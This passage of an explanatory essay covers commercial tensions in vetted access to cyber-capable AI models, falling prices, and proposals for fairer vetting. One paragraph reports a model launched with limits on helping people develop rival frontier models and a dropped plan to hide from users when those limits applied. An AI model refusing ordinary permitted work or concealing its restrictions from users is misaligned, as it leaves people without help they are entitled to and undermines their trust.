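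Early access also has commercial value. CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and for two months they could use a model that most of their smaller competitors could not. Shao reports that OpenAI sees security customers as important to its business sales, and Gartner, a research firm, expects spending on AI cybersecurity to reach $51.3 billion in 2026. The company that decides which applicants to trust therefore also wants to sell to them. It may approve a big customer too easily, or turn away a small researcher who would cost more to vet than they would pay.

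Restrictions can affect competitors directly. Fable 5 launched with limits on how much it would help people develop other frontier models. The Center for AI Safety reports that Anthropic cited concern about faster AI development, but critics suspected it wanted to avoid helping its rivals. Anthropic initially planned to hide from users when these limits applied, but dropped that plan after complaints. Outsiders cannot easily tell a safety restriction from a commercial one if both have the same effect, so the company should at least say when it applies one and why.

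Access has since become broader and cheaper. Mythos Preview cost participants $25 per million input tokens once their credits ran out, while Mythos 5.2 costs $8. Anthropic has offered three tiers of cyber access since October, and its *Cyber Verification Program* lists individual paid plans among those eligible for the programme. OpenAI is extending early defensive testing of Astra to individual researchers. These changes weaken the complaint that restricted access is only for large firms, although applicants must still pass the company's vetting.

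Companies could make vetting fairer without loosening it by publishing the criteria, answering applications within a fixed time, and letting someone outside the sales team hear appeals. A public agency or nonprofit could run the model for organisations too small to protect it themselves, and send them the flaws it finds in their systems, with suggested repairs. A rural hospital would then get much of the benefit without holding an account that a thief could steal.
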